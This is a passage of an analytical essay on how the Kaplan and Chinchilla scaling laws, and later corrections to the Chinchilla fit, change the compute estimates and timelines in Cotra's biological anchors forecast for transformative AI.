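| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The output layer is the last part of the network, which turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. When Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute, they left out this layer and the table at the start of the network that turns tokens into numbers. This hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving out the output layer misses roughly 90% of the compute. The counted size therefore grows much faster than the true size from small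 models to large ones. If data grows in proportion to true size, it will seem to grow more slowly than counted size.

During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models on small budgets, this was at least as long as the entire best run, so these models needed extra tokens to get past it. This inflated the apparent optimal amount of data for small budgets, which made that amount seem to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the warm-up to one token per parameter.

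Kaplan's runs had a similar problem with tuning. Every update used about half a million tokens, so a small model on a small budget got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size.

On RefinedWeb, counting the output layer closes 38% of the gap between 0.835 and 0.497, fixing the warm-up closes 31%, decay closes 9%, and tuning closes the remaining 22%. But the tuned runs reached 0.497 without decay, so it is fairer to credit tuning with decay's 9% as well, for a total of 31%. The three causes are then about equally important, and decay, the cause Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, isn't among them. The shares would probably change somewhat if the corrections were made in a different order. On OpenWebText2, the output layer alone accounts for nearly half of the gap.

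The starting point in these experiments is higher than Kaplan's published 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 and then adjusted it. They knew their batches were too large for small models, so they estimated what smaller batches would have given. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old parameter count and warm-up, they got 0.717. This suggests that Kaplan's adjustment had already corrected for most of the tuning problem, and that the parameter count and warm-up account for nearly all of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50.

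Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put even more weight on how parameters are counted. They used the loss formula fitted to the Chinchilla runs to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, and counted parameters as Kaplan had. Fitting a power law to these curves gave an allocation exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used in the formula. So even if the Chinchilla law were exactly true, counting parameters Kaplan's way for models of those sizes would produce something like Kaplan's result. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they counted Kaplan's way. Changing how the learning rate decayed moved the exponent by only about 0.03.

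This would leave nothing for the warm-up to explain, but Porian and colleagues found it nearly as important as the count. The results probably differ because of scale. Pearce and Song's artificial models go down to 790 parameters by Kaplan's count, and at that size the parts he left out make up over 99% of the network. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute, close to the amount Kaplan and colleagues used, and actually varied the warm-up, so their split is the better guide to what happened in 2020. Both groups find that the count matters most and that decay hardly matters.

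Learning rate decay was also why nostalgebraist suspected that Kaplan's other exponent, the 0.74 for avoiding overfitting, was too low. Porian and colleagues didn't test overfitting, but their result makes that argument weaker than it looked in 2022.

These errors all shrink with scale, which is the most useful fact about them for a forecast about enormous models. As models and training runs grow, the output layer becomes a negligible part of the network and a fixed warm-up becomes a negligible part of the run. Large models are also less sensitive to tuning. Kaplan's steep exponent describes how a particular set of small models moved out of the range where the errors were large. Extending it to a model a thousand times the size of GPT-3 assumes that this shift never ends. With all the corrections in place, Porian and colleagues found that the best ratio on RefinedWeb stayed between 14 and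 16 tokens per parameter across their range of compute budgets, whereas it had ranged from 8 to 1,536 in the reproduction of Kaplan's set-up.

They tuned the settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which is a weakness because it could favour that ratio. They think this probably didn't change the result much, and the same settings worked about as well on the second collection of text.

### An error in the published constants

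The loss formula had recommended three times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla actually got, and for two years nobody explained why. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced this to a mistake in the fit. DeepMind hadn't released the data, so the Epoch AI researchers recovered it from a figure in the paper, working out each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs. They set aside five that had very little data for their size and unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

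L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The old constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale and the new ones imply about 20, in line with the other two methods. The allocation exponent rises from 0.46 to 0.51.

Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the program met its stopping condition too early. The published constants were also rounded too coarsely. The paper gives q as 0.28, while a comment left in its source file gives 0.2849. Because D is so large, this small difference changes the data penalty by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

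Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent from the loss formula. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had done a little over 400.

In the form of Cotra's rule, and using the constants before rounding, the published fit is D = 0.56·N^1.19 and the corrected fit is D = 63·N^0.95. The coefficients differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but the two rules agree at about 350 million parameters, well inside the range of models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Above that size, the gap between them grows. At a trillion parameters, the corrected rule gives 16 trillion tokens, while the published table gives 94 trillion. At 10 trillion parameters, the figures are 144 trillion and 1,430 trillion. A forecaster who extended the published constants to a brain-sized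 model would therefore greatly overestimate how much data it needs.

Besiroglu and colleagues list several papers that relied on the old constants. They also list some of Epoch AI's own work, including an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

The corrected fit is still uncertain. The standard error on the allocation exponent is 0.018, which gives an 80% interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.04 for the data exponent. Cotra's 0.8, chosen for a model of fixed size, is a little below that range. For budgets of 1e26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the best ratio is between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter. The familiar ratio of 20 is a sensible middle value, but this tenfold range is too wide to treat it as exact, as people often do.

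### Ambiguous parameter counts and other checks

A second oddity in the Chinchilla paper is that none of the parameter counts it lists for 50 models match what the standard formula gives for the models' listed dimensions. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. The average difference is 7.4% and the largest is 15.2%. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of parameters in each attention layer instead of the standard four, matches 44 of the 50 counts.

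Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss formula with each of the three sets of parameter counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. The ratio falls slightly as compute grows, by 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase with the listed counts and by 0.6 with counts from the standard formula. So if the standard formula is right, the optimal number of training tokens is slightly closer to being exactly proportional to model size than the original Chinchilla paper suggested.

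They also deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what kinds of error would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changes the ratio of tokens to parameters but keeps it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters affects the result much more, because it changes the counts of small models by a large percentage and those of large models hardly at all. When they subtracted parameters, larger budgets seemed to need fewer tokens per parameter. Subtracting parameters is the same kind of mistake as leaving out the output layer, and it moves the result toward Kaplan's.

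Schaeffer and colleagues trained no new models, so their study checks DeepMind's arithmetic but not whether other training runs would give the same answer. The best evidence on that still comes from Porian and colleagues, who used different text and code. Their scaling law predicts that the best model size for Chinchilla's training compute is within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

The fixed-budget method has problems too. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the valleys in the loss aren't true parabolas. When p and q differ, each valley is also lopsided, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is slightly to one side of the valley's true minimum. In noise-free simulations using DeepMind's published constants, the exponent is still exactly right and the coefficient is off by at most about 4%, which is too small to matter for a forecast.

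Real experiments are messier, because researchers don't always centre their range of sizes on the best one. When Czech and colleagues applied the method to the runs Meta used to plan Llama 3, its estimate of the best number of training tokens was about 60% higher than the estimate from a direct fit of the loss formula. Yet training at that ratio would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute. Loss changes very little near the best ratio, so a developer can miss it by a wide margin and waste little compute, but the exact ratio is also hard to measure. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, the training set-up and the fitting procedure can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

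The formula may also be too simple. It treats the size penalty and the data penalty as separate, so extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Kaplan's formula for overfitting let the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both formulas and tests the result on the Farseer runs. For models larger than those in the fit, the combined formula predicts loss with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error (0.47 against 1.48). But on the points furthest from the fitted data, the two formulas have similar errors (2.32 and 2.46), and a brain-sized model is much further from the fitted data than any of those points.

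## How much more compute do the neural network anchors need under the newer law?

Under the Chinchilla law, a brain-sized model needs between 9 and 400 times as much training data as it did under Cotra's rule, and its training compute rises by the same factor. Most of that range comes from Cotra's rule, because her report supports two coefficients that differ by a factor of about 40.

Cotra's central model has 3e14 parameters. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 6e15 data points, counting each token as one data point. That is 20,000 times as many tokens as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

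The formula in Cotra's video-game example, 1,700·N^0.8, gives 6.5e14 data points at this size, so the new law multiplies the data requirement by about 9. The replica of her model uses a coefficient of about 40 instead of 1,700 and gives 1.5e13 data points, so the increase is about 400-fold. The increase is 270-fold if we start from 2.2e13, the median that one reader of her report quotes.

Training compute in the framework is F × H × the number of data points. If F is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training compute under the new law is H × 6e31 FLOP.

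| Median training FLOP | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median H, in subjective seconds | 32 | 3.2e4 | 3.2e7 |
| Old rule, coefficient of 40 | 5e30 | 5e33 | 5e36 |
| Old rule, coefficient of 1,700 | 2e32 | 2e35 | 2e38 |
| Cotra's published median | 1e31 | 3e34 | 1e38 |
| Chinchilla law, 20 per parameter | 1.9e33 | 1.9e36 | 1.9e39 |
| Increase over the published median | 190 times | 63 times | 19 times |

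The increase shrinks from left to right because Cotra's medians rise by about 3.5 OOM from one band to the next, while the median horizon rises by only 3 OOM. Rohin Shah's version of her results, H × 1e30 FLOP, is proportional to the horizon, so the new law raises it 60-fold, or by 1.8 OOM, in every band. This 60-fold increase is probably the best single answer for a literal substitution, since it is based on the compute estimates themselves and doesn't require choosing a coefficient.

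The newer law moves the long-horizon median closer to the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP, from a thousand times below it to about 50 times below it. Cotra gives a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough, which leaves only a 10% probability that more would be needed.

Cotra also considered data requirements close to the newer law's 20 data points per parameter. She writes that her long-horizon estimate could be too low if training takes orders of magnitude more than ten data points per parameter, so ten was apparently still compatible with the long-horizon anchor. But her medians imply only 0.1 to 1 data points per parameter, so the remark probably describes the upper part of her range.

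The ratio of 20 data points per parameter is a long extrapolation. The largest model in DeepMind's fits had 16 billion parameters, and a brain-sized model is about 19,000 times larger. Extending Epoch AI's corrected version of the loss formula to 3e14 parameters gives about 3.7e15 data points, or 12 per parameter. The faulty constants in the original paper give about 8e16 data points, and using them would have raised every figure in the new row by another order of magnitude.

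### Two re-estimates from 2022

Jacob Hilton made one of the first re-estimates, in a comment on nostalgebraist's post about the Chinchilla paper. He changed only the exponent, from 0.8 to 1. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current models, the extra 0.2 multiplies the data by 100,000^0.2, or 10. Hilton thought this would push the forecast back by "a few years" for anyone who puts weight on the neural network anchors.

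Hilton's method assumes that the old and new rules agree for models of current size and diverge only above it. With the higher coefficient, they do agree at a fairly ordinary size, since setting 1,700·N^0.8 equal to 20·N gives N = 85^5, or about 4.4 billion parameters. A brain-sized model is 68,000 times larger, so the new rule's requirement is 68,000^0.2, or 9.2, times the old one's. Hilton's tenfold increase is therefore almost the same as the result of direct substitution with the higher coefficient.

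It is less clear that 100,000 was the right multiple. A model with 3e14 parameters is only about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, so the exponent alone would raise compute 4.4-fold. But at GPT-3's size the Chinchilla law already requires 2.1 times as much data as the higher-coefficient rule, which brings the total increase to 9.2-fold. Hilton left out this difference at GPT-3's size, but his round number makes up for it.

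The other re-estimate comes from the forecaster Lukas Finnveden, who built the replica and has been extrapolating language models' benchmark scores since 2020. In a comment on his own post, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he used the replica to rerun the neural network anchor with two changes. He raised the mean of the exponent from 0.8 to 1, and he raised the data for a model with 1e12 parameters from a median of 160 billion data points to 21.2 trillion, the figure in DeepMind's table. Together, these changes raised median compute by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

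Using only the medians gives a very similar result. Data increases from 160 billion to 21.2 trillion, a factor of 134. The parameter count of 3e14 is 300 times 1e12, and 300^0.2 is 3.1. Multiplying 134 by 3.1 gives an increase in compute of about 420-fold, or 2.6 OOM. The level of the rule accounts for 2.1 OOM and the exponent for only 0.5.

So Finnveden and Hilton disagree about how much data the old rule required for models that people could already train, not about the new law, though neither mentions the disagreement. The replica's rule isn't close to the Chinchilla law at any practical model size, and the two give the same data requirement at about 32 parameters.

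Some of Finnveden's increase isn't really news from DeepMind. At GPT-3's size, the replica's rule gives 39 billion data points, and OpenAI had already used 300 billion tokens in 2020. Going from the old rule to a brain-sized model under the new law therefore has three parts:

| Step | Data multiplied by |
|---|---|
| From the replica's figure for GPT-3 to the tokens OpenAI used | 7.6 |
| From the tokens OpenAI used to 20 per parameter | 12 |
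| From the higher exponent, between GPT-3's size and 3e14 parameters | 4.4 |

The product is about 400, but only the last two steps, which multiply to about 50, come from the Chinchilla result. The first step corrects a starting point that was already low in 2020, at least if a data point is a token. Someone who calibrated Cotra's rule to GPT-3's actual training run and then learned of DeepMind's result would have raised the compute estimate by 1.7 OOM, or about 50-fold, which is close to the 60-fold increase over her medians.

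Finnveden also found that the increase varied across the distribution, from about 2 OOM at the 5th percentile to 3.5 at the 95th. Most of this variation comes from the exponent, because the gap between the rules widens as models get larger. The gap is 2.1 OOM at 1e12 parameters, 2.6 at 3e14, and 3.1 at 1e17. Very high compute estimates tend to come from very large models, so the newer law raises them most. Finnveden had also halved the standard deviation of the exponent, to 0.1, because 1 is a more natural value for the exponent and other evidence already pointed towards it. That change alone would have narrowed the distribution.

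### Tokens and subjective seconds

All of these calculations treat a token as a data point, which is questionable. The Chinchilla law measures data in tokens, while Cotra's formula measures it in effective horizons, whose length is given in subjective seconds, and a person reads several tokens per second. Cotra converts GPT-3's 300 billion tokens into about 100 billion subjective seconds, which implies about three tokens per second. Her figure for average reading speed, about four words per second, implies about five, since a token is about three quarters of a word.

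If one data point is a subjective second of reading, the 6e15 tokens make up far fewer data points.

| One data point is | Data points at 3e14 parameters | Increase over 1,700·N^0.8 | Increase over 40·N^0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 6e15 | 9 times | 400 times |
| One subjective second of three tokens | 2e15 | 3 times | 130 times |
| One subjective second of five tokens | 1.2e15 | 2 times | 80 times |

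The conversion can remove 0.5 to 0.7 OOM. With the higher coefficient, that is most of the increase, so someone who accepts both that coefficient and the conversion could reasonably conclude that Cotra's data rule needed almost no correction. With the lower coefficient, at least 1.9 OOM of the increase remain.

The discount applies only if the old rule counted subjective seconds. Kaplan's experiments counted tokens, and if Cotra carried their counts over unchanged, the old and new figures are in the same unit and their ratio needs no discount. Her rule also drew on game-playing models, whose data points last minutes, so it probably doesn't use a consistent unit of text. The unit problem could therefore justify a discount of at most 0.7 OOM, and zero is also defensible.

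The unit matters more for the absolute amount of compute. Cotra's short-horizon band starts at one subjective second, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also gives language model pretraining a horizon of 1. But a language model gets feedback at every token, and a token takes only a third or a fifth of a subjective second. At three tokens per second, training a brain-sized model only to predict text would take 1e16 × 1/3 × 6e15, or 2e31 FLOP.

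A second calculation does not use subjective seconds. Training a Transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 3e14 parameters on 6e15 tokens would take 6 × 3e14 × 6e15, or about 1.1e31 FLOP. The two results differ by a factor of about two because Cotra's F and N imply 11 FLOP per parameter per token, while an ordinary Transformer uses about 6.

An ordinary brain-sized language model, trained on as much text as the Chinchilla law recommends, would take about 1e31 FLOP, which matches the short-horizon median Cotra published in 2020. The table's 1.9e33 is higher because it also assumes that an average data point takes 32 subjective seconds. If predicting text would be enough, the 2020 short-horizon figure needs no increase, although it was based on far less data and a longer horizon.

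For longer horizons, the compute estimate depends mostly on the assumption that a brain-sized model needs 6e15 data points however long each one is, and hardly at all on the number of tokens in a second. DeepMind measured how many next-token predictions a model should train on, but nobody has measured whether a model that gets feedback once a year needs just as many year-long attempts.

Cotra gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose an agent has to learn to control a complicated body, with feedback at every step, and also to learn that walking left brings a reward after 10,000 steps. The second lesson is much simpler and may need few examples. If one data point in 10,000 takes 10,000 steps and the rest take one, the average horizon is about two steps. In the formula, nearly all of the 6e15 data points could then be short, with H close to the bottom of its range.

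*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests splitting training into phases, each with its own horizon, and adding up the compute. Pretraining would have a horizon of 1, while later training on human ratings arguably has a longer one. The paper doesn't test this approach, but we can roughly estimate its effect. If pretraining a brain-sized model takes 2e31 FLOP, a second phase of day-long tasks would need about 23 billion tasks, or one for every 13,000 parameters, to use as much compute again. With fewer tasks, most of the compute would go to pretraining, where it depends on the token count and the Chinchilla law applies.

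### The genome anchor

The same law also applies to the genome anchor, which assumes a much smaller model of 7.5e8 parameters. That size is well inside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so almost none of the difference between the rules comes from extrapolation. At 20 data points per parameter, the model needs 1.5e10 data points.

| Old figure | Data points at 7.5e8 parameters | Change under the new law |
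|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of 1,700 | 2.1e10 | 30% less |
| Implied by Cotra's published median | 1.9e9 | 8 times more |
| Coefficient of 40 | 5e8 | 30 times more |

With the higher coefficient, the new law slightly lowers the genome anchor. The two rules cross at 4.4 billion parameters, and below that 1,700·N^0.8 gives more data than 20·N. With the lower coefficient, the increase is still 1.5 orders of magnitude. Compute rises from the published median of 3e33 FLOP to about 2.4e34 FLOP.

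The brain-sized model's 3e14 parameters are 400,000 times the genome anchor's 7.5e8. The newer law's exponent is higher by 0.2, and 400,000^0.2 is about 13, so the change in exponent raises the brain-sized estimate about 13 times as much as the genome estimate, whichever coefficient is used. Any remaining difference at the genome's size comes from the level of the rule.

The new law also weakens Cotra's argument that, if the genome's size determined data needs, somebody would already have trained a model to pick up new games. At 20 data points per parameter, the cost of training such a model rises from about $2.25 million to $45 million, so the lack of a success by 2020 is much weaker evidence against that hypothesis. Her estimate for an ordinary network with the same ability hardly changes, because its 3 billion parameters are close to the size at which both laws require the same amount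 of data. It needs 6e10 data points under the new law and 6.5e10 under the old one, and training costs a little over $200 million either way.

The law may not apply to a genome-like model at all. Such a model would perform more than ten million FLOP per parameter every subjective second, while DeepMind's models perform a few per token. Cotra expected that finding a good model of this kind might be harder than ordinary training, and that data needs would then grow faster with model size than they do in current networks. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess about how many of an ordinary network's data points have to be long. On that reading, 20 tokens per parameter is an odd ratio to apply, because it comes from models whose data points are all as short as possible.

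### From orders of magnitude to years

In Cotra's forecast, the later a tenfold increase in compute is needed, the more years it takes to achieve. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the growth assumptions behind the forecast and compares them with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years from 2025. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until about 2040. It would then grow more slowly until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and after that rise with GDP at 3% a year. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

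For the medium- and long-horizon anchors, the algorithmic halving time is two years. Adding the three rates gives 1.4 doublings of effective compute per year. An order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, so each one takes 2.4 years. The short-horizon anchor has a halving time of three years, so each order of magnitude takes 2.7 years.

Spending growth then tapers off. Algorithmic progress does too, because Cotra capped its total at two orders of magnitude for the short horizon, three for the medium and four for the long. The delays below use the medium- and long-horizon rates.

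| Growth in effective compute | Years per OOM | Delay, 9-fold increase | Delay, 60-fold | Delay, 400-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs to about 2040 (2.6 times a year) | 2.4 | 2.3 years | 4.2 years | 6.2 years |
| After spending reaches its cap (1.9 times) | 3.5 | 3.4 years | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| After algorithms also stop improving (1.4 times) | 7.5 | 7.2 years | 13 years | 20 years |
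| Growth Epoch AI measured in the 2020s (10.7 times) | 1.0 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

Hilton's figure of a few years for a tenfold increase matches the first two rows. The tournament's superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, expected slower growth in spending and faster progress in algorithms. Hadshar's figures for their median forecasts imply 3.4 years per tenfold increase, almost the same as the second row.

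Cotra's median date was around 2050, though, and by then her inputs are closer to the third row. A rough reconstruction starts with $1 billion in 2025, which buys 4e26 FLOP at her price of 4e17 FLOP per dollar. If each limit is a hard stop, the medium-horizon anchor gets its last algorithmic improvement in about 2040, spending reaches its cap in about 2042, and the anchor's median becomes affordable in about 2044. After that, only cheaper chips and GDP growth can cover any further increase. A ninefold increase moves the date to about 2051, and a 400-fold increase moves it to about 2063. The delay would be shorter if the limits took hold more gradually.

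The last row of the table uses growth that has already happened. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's inputs implied growth of 3.6 times a year over the period it covers. That is faster than the rate in the first row, probably because she expected spending to rise very quickly before 2025. The measured rate was 10.7 times a year, with a factor of 3.6 from having more compute and a factor of 3.0 from using it better. At that pace, even Finnveden's 2.5 OOM take less than two and a half years to cover, so getting the data rule wrong matters much less than it would have if compute had grown as slowly as Cotra expected.

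Part of that algorithmic progress may be the Chinchilla result, since training a smaller model on more text reaches the same loss with less compute. Including that gain in the fast growth rate while also raising the compute requirement because of Chinchilla counts one discovery twice, in opposite directions. Whether the need for extra data is evidence against short timelines is a separate question from how long a delay it causes within the framework.

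### How much of the shift reaches the overall forecast

The delays above assume a single threshold that is known exactly. Cotra's forecast uses wide distributions instead, so its dates would shift by less.

Her prior on the data rule already allowed for requirements this high. In the replica, the number of data points for a brain-sized model has a standard deviation of about 1.6 OOM. The new law requires 6e15 data points, which is 2.6 OOM above the median. Under the old distribution, the chance of needing at least that many was about 5%, so the Chinchilla result was surprising. With the higher coefficient and the same spread, the chance was about 27%, which puts the result well within the expected range.

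Replacing the old median with the new one also assumes that a law for predicting text gives the amount of data a transformative task needs, which is the broader question Cotra's distribution addressed. A forecaster who gave the old and new estimates equal weight, averaging their logarithms, would raise compute by half as many OOM as full replacement would, or about 0.5 with the higher coefficient and 1.3 with the lower.

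The wide range for H does more than anything else to limit how much the newer law changes the forecast. Together, the three neural network anchors have a standard deviation of at least 3 OOM, even without the uncertainty about the brain's computing power, and the gaps between the horizon bands contribute the most to it. Suppose the anchors have even odds of being affordable in some year. If their combined distribution is roughly a bell curve, a ninefold increase in required compute lowers those odds from 50% to 38%, a 60-fold increase to about 28%, and a 400-fold increase to 20%. Because these anchors hold 65% of the weight, the overall forecast falls by about 8, 14 or 19 percentage points. These losses would be smaller if we included the uncertainty about the brain, and slightly larger if the genome anchor rises too. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the data rule, so they don't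 change.

The number of years lost again depends on the date. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, Hadshar reports a probability of about 8% that the necessary compute is available by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability rises by nearly two points a year between 2030 and 2050 and by about 0.6 points a year afterwards, so a drop of eight points equals a delay of roughly four years before 2050 and 12 years after it.

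A modest change in beliefs about horizons could cancel the smaller increases. The horizon bands are three OOM apart, so moving a third of the neural network weight down by one band lowers the average requirement by one OOM, about as much as Hilton's correction raises it. Cancelling Finnveden's increase would require moving nearly all of the weight down a band. Cotra uses a simple model to show how easily such shifts can happen. In it, some fraction of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if that fraction is 0.2 and 15 minutes if it is 0.8, a difference of more than 5 OOM, or about twice Finnveden's correction. Cotra had no measurement to choose between the two fractions.

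Cotra also expected the horizon to shrink over time. Human feedback, imitation of experts and breaking long problems into short steps could all shorten it, and she thought horizons of a few subjective minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would shift probability towards shorter horizons in later years, but she left this shift out of her calculation.

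## Does needing more data per parameter lengthen or shorten the forecast?

Needing more data per parameter lengthens the forecast if transformative AI requires a model of a certain size, but shortens it if transformative AI requires a certain level of performance. Cotra's framework fixes the size, so DeepMind's discovery of a way to train language models with less compute raises her estimate of the compute that training will need. Several people found this absurd in 2022. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on an assumption about the brain that is hard to defend.

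GPT-3 shows on a small scale how the Chinchilla law could either shorten or lengthen the forecast. OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. According to the loss formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, a model with 41 billion parameters and about 780 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with 61% of the compute. The law therefore reduces the compute needed if the goal is to match GPT-3's loss. But DeepMind recommends 3.7 trillion tokens for a model with 175 billion parameters, and training GPT-3 on that many would have taken about twelve times as much compute as OpenAI used.

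The first calculation uses a smaller model to reach the same loss as GPT-3. The second keeps the model at GPT-3's size and trains it on more tokens, which would have removed about 40% of GPT-3's reducible loss (the part above the floor E that no model can get below). The twelvefold increase therefore produces a better model than GPT-3, while the lower figure is for a model that is just as good.

### The same fork at brain size

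Cotra's central model has 3e14 parameters and would train on 6.5e14 tokens under the higher-coefficient version of her old rule. Given that, we can use the loss formula to find the model that reaches the same loss with the least compute.

With the corrected constants, the penalty for limited size is 482.01/(3e14)^0.3478, or 0.0044, and the penalty for limited data is 2085.43/(6.5e14)^0.3658, or 0.0080. The reducible loss is their sum, 0.0124. For the model that reaches that loss with the least compute, p times the size penalty equals q times the data penalty, so the size penalty is q/(p + q) of the total, or 51%. The size penalty is then 0.0064 and the data penalty is 0.0060, and solving for N and D gives the last column below. The middle column repeats the calculation with the constants DeepMind originally published.

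| | Brain-sized model, old data rule | Cheapest equal, published constants | Cheapest equal, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3e14 | 1.0e13 | 1.1e14 |
| Tokens | 6.5e14 | 3.2e15 | 1.4e15 |
| Tokens per parameter | 2.2 | 320 | 13 |
| Training FLOP (6ND) | 1.2e30 | 1.9e29 | 8.9e29 |

With the published constants, a model with a thirtieth of the parameters reaches the same loss as the brain-sized model using a sixth of the compute, or 1.9e29 FLOP. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, derive a formula for the least compute that reaches a given loss, and it gives the same figure with those constants. With the corrected constants, the model that needs the least compute has about a third of the parameters and uses three quarters of the compute. The corrected figures are the ones to use because the published fit is faulty.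 It attributes 86% of the brain-sized model's reducible loss to a shortage of data, against 64% in the corrected fit, so it exaggerates how much more text would help.

A saving of a quarter is surprisingly small for a model trained on a sixth of the recommended tokens per parameter. It is small because loss changes slowly near the best split between parameters and data. If Cotra's rule had the higher coefficient, her recipe was already fairly efficient, and following DeepMind's result would save little. The saving is larger if her rule assumed less data. The rows below use the corrected constants and start from three readings of her report. The last column converts each saving into time at 2.4 years per order of magnitude, the rate her inputs imply for the years before about 2040.

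| Tokens under the old rule | Parameters of the cheapest equal | Compute, relative to the old rule | Forecast moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5e14 (coefficient of 1,700) | 1.1e14 | 76% | 0.3 years |
| 1e14 (implied by her medium-horizon median) | 2.6e13 | 32% | 1.2 years |
| 1.5e13 (the replica of her model) | 5.0e12 | 8% | 2.6 years |

Holding model size fixed instead delays the forecast by roughly two to six years under the same three readings of Cotra's report. The readings that delay the forecast more under this approach also shorten it more under the other approach, so the choice of what to hold fixed changes the forecast by about two and a half to nine years.

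The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The individual figures are not very reliable, since they extrapolate far beyond the largest model in the fits. The whole reducible loss in the example is 0.0124, while the two sets of constants give values for the floor E that differ by 0.13, about ten times as much. The formula also describes only next-token prediction, and the savings carry over to longer horizons only if model size and data trade off in the same way there.

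### The objection that the old recipe still works

In 2022, Cotra wrote that because her method fixes the model's size first, the lesson of Chinchilla was "that we need more data than I might have thought." A commenter replied that this couldn't be right, because the recipe behind GPT-3 works as well as it did before and anyone can still use it. The commenter argued that learning of a better recipe should only make the forecast date earlier.

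For a fixed target, the commenter's point is close to a theorem, since discovering another way to train a model can't raise the minimum compute needed to reach that target. The reply in the discussion was that Cotra's target isn't fixed in that sense. If the brain was trained roughly optimally, and optimal training of a network that size takes more data than people thought, then matching the brain takes more compute. The better recipe reduces the compute needed if the forecaster is instead aiming for a particular loss.

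The objection also overlooks that a paper can both offer a better recipe and change what people should expect from the old one, as the Chinchilla paper did. Kaplan's formula has no floor on loss, and for 3e14 parameters and 6.5e14 tokens it predicts a loss of about 0.90. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts 1.83. The two groups used different text and tokenizers, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but most of the difference comes from the floor. A forecaster who had counted on a loss of 0.90 would now have to conclude that no amount of compute would reach it. In a comment under their own post on the paper, nostalgebraist also points to an appendix in which the returns to extra compute start to shrink at the largest scales. The suggested explanation is that larger models approach their final loss faster and also have a lower final loss, but the first benefit fades as models grow,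 leaving only the second.

Cotra's data rule was a guess about how much training would be enough. The old recipe is still a route to transformative AI only if that guess was right. DeepMind found that a network trained on so few tokens per parameter performs much worse than a network of its size could. This is evidence against the guess, but weak evidence, because nobody knows how low a transformative model's loss must be.

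### Shrinking the model

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, replied to Jacob Hilton's estimate of a few years' delay in a comment under nostalgebraist's post. Kokotajlo thought the result should shorten timelines overall, because any given level of performance now took less compute to reach. In Cotra's model, this meant "lowering our estimate for how many parameters will be needed."

The reduction in model size doesn't have to be large to cancel the delay. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, training data is proportional to the parameter count, N. If computation per subjective second is also proportional to N, training compute is proportional to N². A model a third of the size then cancels a ninefold increase in compute, one about an eighth of the size cancels a 60-fold increase, and one a twentieth of the size cancels a 400-fold increase. Cotra's estimate of N was uncertain by much more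 than a factor of 20.

Cotra had already made a similar adjustment when she lowered her estimate of the model's computation to allow for developers using fewer parameters. If each parameter needs more data than she thought, developers have a stronger reason to use fewer, and the reduction should be larger. Neither Hilton nor Finnveden changed it, so their re-estimates are probably too high even for someone who accepts Cotra's way of choosing a model size.

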